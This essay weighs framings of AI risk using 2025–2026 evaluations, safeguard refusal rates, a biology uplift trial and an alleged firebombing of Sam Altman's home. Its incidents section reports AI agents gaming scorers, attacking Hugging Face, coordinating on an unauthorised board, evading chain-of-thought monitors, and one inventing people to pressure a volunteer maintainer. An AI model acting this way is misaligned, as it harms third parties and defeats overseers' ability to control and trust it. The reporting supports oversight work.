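The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-run company. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, and AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards and one of Windows' defences. A set-up mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models had no login credentials or internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably benefited from the same mistake and still failed, so the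 mistake doesn't explain the improvement.

AISI also estimates how long a task models can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. The length would nearly triple in a year at the slower rate and increase nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI's figures for the newest models are rough because it has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

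Based on the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their computers, told them that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It considered it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that the prime minister had also seen the findings before saying it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI.

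AISI's results did not delay the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had put on sale two weeks before AISI published them. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

That same week, an AI-assisted attack left millions of British benefit claimants without many of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for a fifth day. The government had not said who was responsible, and nobody yet knew whether limits on the newest models would have hindered the attackers. But three years of increasingly alarming test results had not made the department secure enough to withstand the attack.

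### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

AI companies set danger thresholds to turn test results into precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards that each level of ability requires. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

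On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. Experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. AISI's December results support OpenAI's judgement, so in this case OpenAI used the threshold to identify a dangerous ability three months before an outside body published similar evidence.

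The consequences were modest. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders planned for later. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests using "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

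A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that looks for misuse across conversations, but the calculation shows why a company needs to monitor accounts as well as train models to refuse.

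In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them before Anthropic closed the group's accounts. If the report is right, monitoring detected a real threat and probably prevented some harm. However, companies have good reasons to watch for criminals even if nobody fears extinction, as banks and email providers do.

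### Help with biological weapons

The best experiment on whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology found little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research organisation Active Site, reports a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

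| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the main series of tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.76 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |

The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Combining the five, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it.

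The trial is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not make ordinary people competent virologists in a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who have fewer practical skills to learn, or about models from late 2026. Only nine people finished the main series, so the trial could detect only a very large effect.

In December 2025 the British government gave a more alarming account. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. This claim and the trial's result could both be true, because AI could help some people with some tasks without helping many complete a whole procedure. But a minister who read only the press release would probably not expect the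 trial's result.

Companies had tightened their safeguards before anyone knew the trial's results. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI took a similar precaution that July. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for the next, about 40 times as long. The extra time might deter a casual user but not a determined group, and the testers succeeded with every system they tested.

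Safeguards are harder to maintain on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In October 2026, AISI published a test of protein-design models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked and did little damage to legitimate uses, but further training could undo it. AISI also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biology tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to those tools achieves little.

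All this evidence comes from tests. It documents a risk but does not show that the safeguards have prevented a biological attack. An absence of attacks would not show that either, because such attacks were very rare before AI.

### The incidents of 2026

AI agents acting beyond their permission are the threat closest to the one the existential-risk narrative describes. The measures have their most mixed record against this threat, because several of the incidents began inside tests of dangerous abilities.

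OpenAI agents working on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible, began to cheat and look for ways to satisfy the software that scored them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked together, and that the attack on Hugging Face became part of their research into the scoring. About 700 took part in the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. OpenAI's own account covers two months of activity that nobody at the company had noticed. The public first learned of the break-in from Hugging Face.

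OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Two were from METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced models, and one was a contractor from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the team spent six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised.

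Without the investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what happened. But The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI set the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' explanations. METR did not notice the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

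One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". There is no scale for checking that estimate. Someone who favours the resilience framing could attribute the same facts to the company's failure to monitor its own network. Both readings justify some of the same repairs, including better isolation and faster detection.

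Anthropic disclosed later in July that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity tests. An outside contractor's test environment had accidentally remained connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics website and opened non-public files.

On 21 July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Four days later, AI agents in one of those evaluations began targeting real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer who maintained the project.

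The volunteer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm. Ordinary code review by a person did more to protect the public here than any measure designed for advanced AI. AISI admits the margin was narrow in several cases.

AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The test therefore exposed strangers to a risk they would not otherwise have faced. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. If so, its agents were more dangerous in the laboratory than in customers' hands. Tests are still worth running if the alternative is to discover these tendencies after release, but testers need containment good enough for the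 abilities they are looking for. AISI has since begun to add live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

### Why outside evaluators matter

OpenAI and AISI reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra was better behaved than its predecessor. To test its models after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them very hard problems and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope.

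AISI built a different simulation based on lessons from earlier incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly which systems were in scope.

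Both results could be right, because a model may misbehave in some situations and not in others. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It may also have behaved differently because it recognised signs of a simulation. Still, anyone who read only OpenAI's results would have thought the problem was largely solved. AISI tested the model before its release on 3 September but published its findings on 28 September, when customers already had the model.

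Companies monitor models partly by reading the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI disclosed that, in its own tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, the outside evaluator METR described 44 incidents in which agents at major AI companies had acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping test environments or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At about the same time, OpenAI's agents were beginning the activity that led to the Hugging Face incident. METR had correctly described the danger, but its report had not led OpenAI to contain it.

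Evaluators depend on companies for access, and the law requires little of those companies. Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained that incident reporting was still voluntary, and under federal law it is. California's SB 53 does require some reports, but a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators wrote the law with catastrophes in mind, and it could miss smaller failures that might come before one.

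OpenAI may have protected the public when it held back a badly behaved model in September, though customers had to wait until November for GPT-6.2 Astra. No one knows whether the earlier model would have harmed anyone.

### Restricting models or strengthening defences

Supporters of non-proliferation want to keep the most dangerous models away from attackers, but a company can restrict only its own models. Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026. Within about a month, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also finish The Last Ones, a cyber test, and concluded that the gains were not limited to one developer's models, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

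In July, AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of restricted models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The NCSC expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027. Restricting access therefore gives defenders some extra months, and its value depends on how they use that time.

Advocates of resilience would spend the money on defences that work whoever the attacker is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, so the best place to stop phishing is the email system. The NCSC followed the same logic after the December test, telling organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet, repair flaws within hours, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies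 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the NCSC itself admits none of this advice is new.

The two approaches act on different parts of the same sum:

expected damage = number of capable attackers × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

Suppose 100 groups could attack British companies, each has a 10 per cent chance of success, and each success costs £10 million. The expected damage is £100 million. Restricting AI models might halve the number of capable groups, which would reduce the expected damage to £50 million. Better defences might then halve the groups' chance of success and reduce it to £25 million. But if the restriction also kept good tools from defenders and so doubled the chance of success to 20 per cent, the expected damage would be £100 million again. Once an equally capable open model appeared, the number of groups would return to 100,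 but better defences would still keep the expected damage to £50 million.

OpenAI concedes that its safeguards for Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. A hospital technician checking whether a flaw is dangerous may ask the same question as a criminal. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to solve this by giving approved defenders earlier or fuller access. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* describes a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI offered only to security professionals.

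The early evidence on access for defenders is encouraging. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release but gave it to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software. Mozilla said an early version helped find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which it fixed in a single release. Attackers can't use those flaws against anyone who has installed the update. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in widely used browser software, and the company began reporting them to the people who could fix them.

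These repairs are probably the best examples of harm prevented, though nobody knows how many of the flaws an attacker would have found. They also combine both approaches, since the restriction gave Mozilla time to repair Firefox before similar models spread. Small organisations benefit less. A browser updates itself, but a town hall with a fifteen-year-old database needs someone to replace it, and early access to a model doesn't pay for the replacement.

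Biological threats are a harder case for advocates of resilience because some harms spread faster than anyone can repair them. Covid vaccines arrived extraordinarily fast, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, but more than 1.5 million people had died by then. Nobody can undo the spread of a virus the way a company restores its files from a backup. A single successful attack could do so much damage that, in the sum above, reducing the number of capable attackers for even a few months would be worth a great deal. Permanent loss of control over AI is the extreme case of damage that can't be repaired.

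Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent biological attacks by checking whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The software's makers then improved it, and on average it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Screening helps against terrorists whether or not they use AI, but in most places the law did not require it, so a customer whom one company refused could try another.

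In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, doubt that anyone can keep AI's knowledge from attackers. They argue that safeguards break easily, open models follow closely behind the leading ones, and America can't control what other countries release. They suggest something like traditional civil defence, with medicines and other countermeasures kept ready in many places. But they warn that governments have always been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never arrive. A vivid account of the threat might help overcome that reluctance, so advocates of resilience may also need to raise some alarm.

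### Whether national security alone would have been enough

Governments would probably have tested AI's hacking ability without any talk of extinction. Spies and criminals already used computers to attack hospitals and power grids, and the NCSC dates from 2016. The Trump administration rejected warnings about extinction but kept America's AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 the center worked with AISI to test the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Governments would probably also have tested whether AI could help people make biological weapons, which they have feared for a century.

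But they might have started later. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, when models could do very little. Without those early measurements, it could not have shown how quickly the trend was speeding up. A security agency with limited staff would have had little reason to study models that failed at beginners' exercises.

The case is weakest for agents that act beyond their permission. Generous and colleagues call such systems a "blind spot" in security doctrine, which deals with hostile states and people. A self-directed AI system would have different motives and might be impossible to deter. To explain why the danger is plausible, they cite research on models that deceive their overseers and could copy themselves. Much of the work on those subjects came from people worried about losing control of AI. METR and Redwood Research, which supplied the investigators for Hugging Face, also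 grew out of that concern. Intelligence agencies probably would not have paid for such work in 2022.

Some writers have presented loss of control as a national-security problem. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how ready the American government was for an AI system that escaped human control, the theft of a powerful model, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. It proposed regular emergency drills and resident inspectors at AI companies, like those at nuclear power stations. Dario Amodei's 2026 offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic resembles the inspection proposal. But the paper supports its assumptions partly by citing the 2023 extinction statement, so it does not show what the national-security framing would have produced alone.

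*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a law that would come closer to protecting people. AI companies would have to report serious incidents to a government agency within 24 hours, as part of a system modelled on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. The agency could then investigate and make every relevant company improve its defences. This would have addressed Subramanyam's complaint about voluntary reporting. But the proposal covers only AI systems that companies have released to the public. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it would not have had to report the attack.

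## Violence by people who expect extinction

Warnings of extinction could lead to violence if someone who expects AI to kill everyone decides to kill the people who build it. The tests and thresholds that companies adopted after 2023 would not stop such a person. In April 2026, prosecutors accused a 20-year-old Texan of trying to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

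*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) sets out the FBI's allegations against Daniel Moreno-Gama. At about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April, he allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. Less than 90 minutes later, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

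Police say he was carrying kerosene, incendiary devices and a document in three parts. "Your Last Warning" lists the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and says someone who advocates killing "must lead by example". "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction" discusses the danger AI poses to humanity. The third part is a letter telling Altman that, if he lives, he should take it as "a sign from the divine" to redeem himself.

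If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, fear of extinction was at least part of his motive. Other evidence suggests the same motive. A neighbour told police that Moreno-Gama was obsessed with AI and had said at a barbecue that it could destroy the world, according to the World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper that relayed police records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle.

OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that California charged the suspect with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, since US law counts a Molotov cocktail as a firearm. The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related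 To Attack On AI Company* (2026) quotes the US attorney saying he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" an aim to change public policy or coerce officials. OPB left out that condition, making it look as if he had already decided to do so.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). She also said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI's dangers (América TeVé, *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*). At a hearing on 8 July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution,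 but the defence was not pursuing this for the time being. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

Psychosis would not rule out fear of extinction as a motive, because people often build delusions from ideas they have come across. But it would make the case a poor guide to how others respond to those ideas.

It is also unclear whether he acted alone. In June, SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative might have made the same request.

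### What PauseAI and Stop AI knew of him

Moreno-Gama had used the online forums of two groups that campaign against advanced AI. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they judged ambiguous. PauseAI says he held no role, joined no campaign and attended no event. It condemned the attack and banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

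*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), published in *Fortune*, quotes a message the suspect posted in December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message looks ominous after the attack, but a campaigner might write the same thing before a day of lobbying.

Stop AI, a smaller group that protests outside AI companies' offices, had a more worrying exchange with him several months before the attack. By its account, he introduced himself on its forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

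In November 2025, callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people", and OpenAI told staff to shelter in place. Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, says she had earlier expelled him and his co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

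### How critics used the attack against campaigners

Within days, some online commentators were calling Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". Elmore, who had been travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, instead had to answer questions about a firebomb. She told Goldman that critics had "really smeared" her organisation. Some Stop AI members worried about being associated with the attack. PauseAI accused a few commentators of using the attack to make the whole movement look extremist.

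Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, blamed the campaigners' language. She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric could radicalise anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence", and asked how long those "fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. She agreed that Elmore had never advocated violence.

Calling Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist is unfair on the known facts, since anyone can join a public forum. But Weiss-Blatt's argument doesn't depend on Moreno-Gama's membership, and PauseAI's condemnation of violence doesn't rebut it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want to regulate or pause AI with those that want to destroy technology by force. He also thought it wrong to blame violence on the existence of campaign groups.

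If warnings of extinction do encourage violence, AI companies share the responsibility. Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement himself. After the attack, he wrote that fear of AI was justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

### Other attacks and threats, by motive

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) describes the Altman attack as part of a real trend of violence against the technology industry. The attacks and threats that might belong to such a trend had quite different motives. The table gives examples and is not a full count.

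| Case | What happened | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia data centre, 2021 | Seth Pendley pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre | Hoped to provoke an uprising against the government |
| The Zizians, 2022–2025 | Six deaths linked to a cult-like group whose leader feared AI | Unclear or disputed; none of the dead built AI |
| OpenAI offices, November 2025 | Alleged threats by Kirchner | Opposition to advanced AI |
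| Indianapolis, April 2026 | Shots at the home of a city councillor who had backed a data centre | A note read "No data centers" |
| Altman's home, 10 April 2026 | The Molotov cocktail | Fear of extinction, going by the document |
| Altman's home, two days later | Gunfire | Not established |

Moreno-Gama was in custody at the time of the shooting, and no public evidence connects it to fear of extinction. The Indianapolis note suggests a dispute over local building, which need not involve concern about superintelligence. The Zizians are the hardest to classify. Abrams says their leader, Ziz LaSota, came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. But the dead included a landlord, a border patrol agent and two of the group's own associates, so fear of AI does not explain the choice of victims well.

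That leaves the Molotov cocktail and, less certainly, Kirchner's alleged threats. Two cases in five months are worrying for OpenAI employees, but far too few to establish a trend.

### How expecting the end could lead to violence

Someone could decide that killing an AI executive is self-defence if they believe that AI will kill eight billion people within a few years, that a handful of executives are to blame, and that no law will stop those executives in time. Abrams adds that people who expect an apocalypse may accept greater risks and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares them with Islamic State and with white supremacists who attack power stations and other infrastructure to hasten society's collapse.

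The comparison with violent apocalyptic movements is weak because those movements tell their followers to kill, whereas PauseAI and MIRI tell theirs to seek a treaty. Many people who expect the world to end are peaceful. Jehovah's Witnesses have expected it soon for more than a century, and they refuse military service. They expect God to bring about the end and save the faithful, so they have no reason to attack anyone. In the existential-risk narrative, by contrast, people are causing the end and can prevent it. This gives believers a reason to campaign, but it could also give a few of them a reason to use violence.

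Some versions of the narrative also mention force. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant action by governments under an international agreement, and has said that he opposes violence by individuals. Most readers will understand this distinction, but someone in a mental health crisis might not.

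The case for violence fails even if everything the narrative says about the danger is true. If someone killed OpenAI's chief executive, the company would still have its researchers, computers and models, and its rivals could carry on. The fire at Altman's gate did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra less than five months later. An attack also makes it easier for opponents to dismiss peaceful campaigners. Someone who believes extinction is inevitable has no better reason to attack, because on that belief an attack couldn't prevent it.

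### What 190 million worried people imply

If fear of extinction often led to violence, there should be a great deal of it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and the United States has about 260 million adults:

0.73 × 260 million ≈ 190 million people

If ten of the roughly 190 million people the poll counted as concerned attacked somebody over AI in a year, which is more than the known cases suggest, that would be one person in 19 million. The poll included mild concern, so it may be fairer to use the roughly 45 million who, going by Politico's poll, think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Ten attackers among them would be one in 4.5 million. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans, or about 100 million adults, thought they were living in the end times. Almost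 none of them attack anyone either.

Concern about extinction therefore predicts very little about whether a person will become violent, but the calculation doesn't show that the warnings are harmless. Suppose two people a year would attack AI developers if nobody had ever mentioned extinction, and ten do so after years of warnings. The warnings would then have caused eight attacks a year, even though only one in 19 million worried people would attack. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who had and hadn't heard the warnings, and violence is too rare for any survey to be large enough.

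The American campaign against abortion is a useful comparison. Tens of millions of people believe that abortion kills a human being, and campaigners have named doctors who perform abortions. Anti-abortion attackers murdered eleven people between 1993 and 2015, and bombed or set fire to many clinics. Almost nobody who held the belief hurt anyone, but some doctors wore bulletproof vests to work. AI researchers could end up in a similar position even if the typical person who fears extinction stays as peaceful as they are now.

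### What else has to be true of an attacker

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate radical opinions from radical actions, because most people with extreme opinions never act on them and some people join violent groups before they hold extreme opinions. Friends, a personal grievance or a wish for status can draw someone into violence. In Billet's survey, people who expected the world to end soon gave more support to "extreme action", which meant measures such as martial law rather than private attacks.

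Research on people who attack alone gives more specific warning signs. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe, including some whose plots failed. About a third had a history of mental illness. In 64 per cent of cases, the person had told family or friends that they intended to engage in terrorism-related activity, and in more than 80 per cent, other people knew about the person's grievance.

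These signs are more useful than a person's beliefs about AI, but they would still produce many false alarms. The researchers studied only attackers and plotters, so their figures can't show how many peaceful people have the same history. The great majority of people with mental illness never attack anyone. An announced intention is the most useful sign because it is much rarer than the others. By the public accounts, Moreno-Gama wrote about his grievance, asked whether he could discuss violence and, according to his lawyer, was seriously ill. His case alone can't show which of these mattered most, or whether he would have found another cause if he had never heard of AI.

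### Softer language and lawful routes

Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to avoid "doomerism" and base what they say on facts rather than fear. Some experimental evidence supports choosing words carefully. Nathan Kalmoe (2014) found that mildly violent political metaphors, such as "fighting" for the future, raised support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. He measured attitudes, not attacks, and the metaphors were not about extinction.

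People who believe extinction is likely object that silence also does harm. If Evan Hubinger of Anthropic really puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, hiding his estimate would deprive voters and legislators of something they might want to know. If the public later found out, it would trust the companies even less. A company could also use the risk of violence as an excuse to quiet its critics.

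Speakers can avoid much of this conflict by separating the estimate from the language around it. Hubinger can give his figure without calling anyone a murderer or saying that the law is useless. He could also say outright that attacking an AI company would not reduce the risk. Neither would understate the danger as he sees it, but Weiss-Blatt would still object to campaigners insisting that extinction is imminent.

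Campaigners argue that organised movements give frightened people a lawful alternative to violence. PauseAI argues that without such movements, desperate individuals would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising mattered more after the attack because it would "give people something other than violence to do". Lubrano makes a similar point about the Luddites, English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machinery.

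Moreno-Gama's case doesn't fit this argument well. He had found two groups that offered peaceful ways to act, and his lawyer says he had publicly supported peaceful measures, but prosecutors say he attacked anyway. He may have thought lawful action didn't work. If so, Congress could do more than PauseAI to make it credible, by holding hearings and voting on bills. If psychosis drove him, a hearing probably wouldn't have made any difference.

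Campaign groups could also do more when someone raises the subject of violence. Stop AI was right to refuse to discuss it, but the man who raised it then left, and nobody there knew what he did next. A moderator could ask the person privately what they mean, and contact a crisis service or the police if the answer is alarming. Most of these conversations would be harmless. Police might not have been able to do much in his case, since asking about a forum's rules isn't a crime.

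## How the framings compare for life, liberty and welfare

Even if everyone who fears AI stays peaceful, governments have to decide which of its dangers to spend money on reducing and whose freedom to limit. The four framings support different decisions, partly because each starts with the dangers to different people.

| Framing | Whose lives come first | Effect on liberty | Welfare gains and losses that count | Easy to overlook |
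|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk narrative | Everyone alive and, for some, future generations | Protects humanity's power to govern itself; strains freedom to research, publish and build | Survival and a good long-term future, sometimes weighed against lost cures | Attacks and injustices that humanity would survive |
| Present-harms framing | People AI already hurts, often those with little power | Protects privacy, equal treatment and fair hearings; can strain free speech | Wages, working conditions, access to loans and housing, children's safety | Dangers that have no victims yet |
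| National-security framing | One country's citizens and its allies | Protects independence from hostile states; strains privacy, open research and trade | A military and economic lead | Harm to foreigners, and harm by one's own government and companies |
| Resilience framing | People exposed to attacks and failures, whatever the cause | Protects freedom to build and share AI; strains few liberties | The benefits of widely available AI, and the costs of disruption | Harm too fast or too permanent to repair |

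Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. An advocate of resilience might agree, because hospital technicians could use it to repair their systems. A security official would object that a hostile state would also get it for free. Someone focused on present harms might welcome a rival to the biggest companies but worry about stalkers using the model to break into phones. Someone who fears extinction would point out that nobody can recall a published model if later versions prove uncontrollable.

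The resilience and present-harms framings are distinct, although people sometimes treat them as one because supporters of both are sceptical about extinction. A law scholar separates them in a Jotwell review, arguing that the case for treating AI as a normal technology doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. For example, a backup restores a hospital's records but doesn't help a job applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejected. Ali combines the two framings in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, accepting that AI is normal and concluding that governments should regulate the cloud companies it runs on, much as American legislators once regulated the prices charged by railways that carried most of the country's coal.

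### When a policy pays for itself

Governments already put a monetary value on reducing small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would pay $13 million in total to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. The increase reflects changes in prices and real incomes.

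A policy that reduces everyone's risk of death breaks even when:

reduction in risk = cost ÷ (population × value of a statistical life)

As an illustration, take an AI policy that costs the United States $100 billion, with 340 million people and $13 million a life:

$100 billion ÷ (340 million × $13 million) ≈ 1 in 44,000

That is less than a fifth of the average American's chance of dying on the road in a year. A policy that reduced the chance of everyone dying by that much would be worth $100 billion even if nobody cared about foreigners or future generations.

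The framing affects how large a reduction in extinction risk would justify spending $100 billion. If all 8 billion people alive are counted at the American value of a statistical life, a reduction of about one in a million is enough. Counting future generations lowers the threshold further. Someone focused on present harms might note that the spending has to prevent about 7,700 expected deaths to break even, and ask whether cleaner air or safer roads would prevent more, sooner and with less guesswork.

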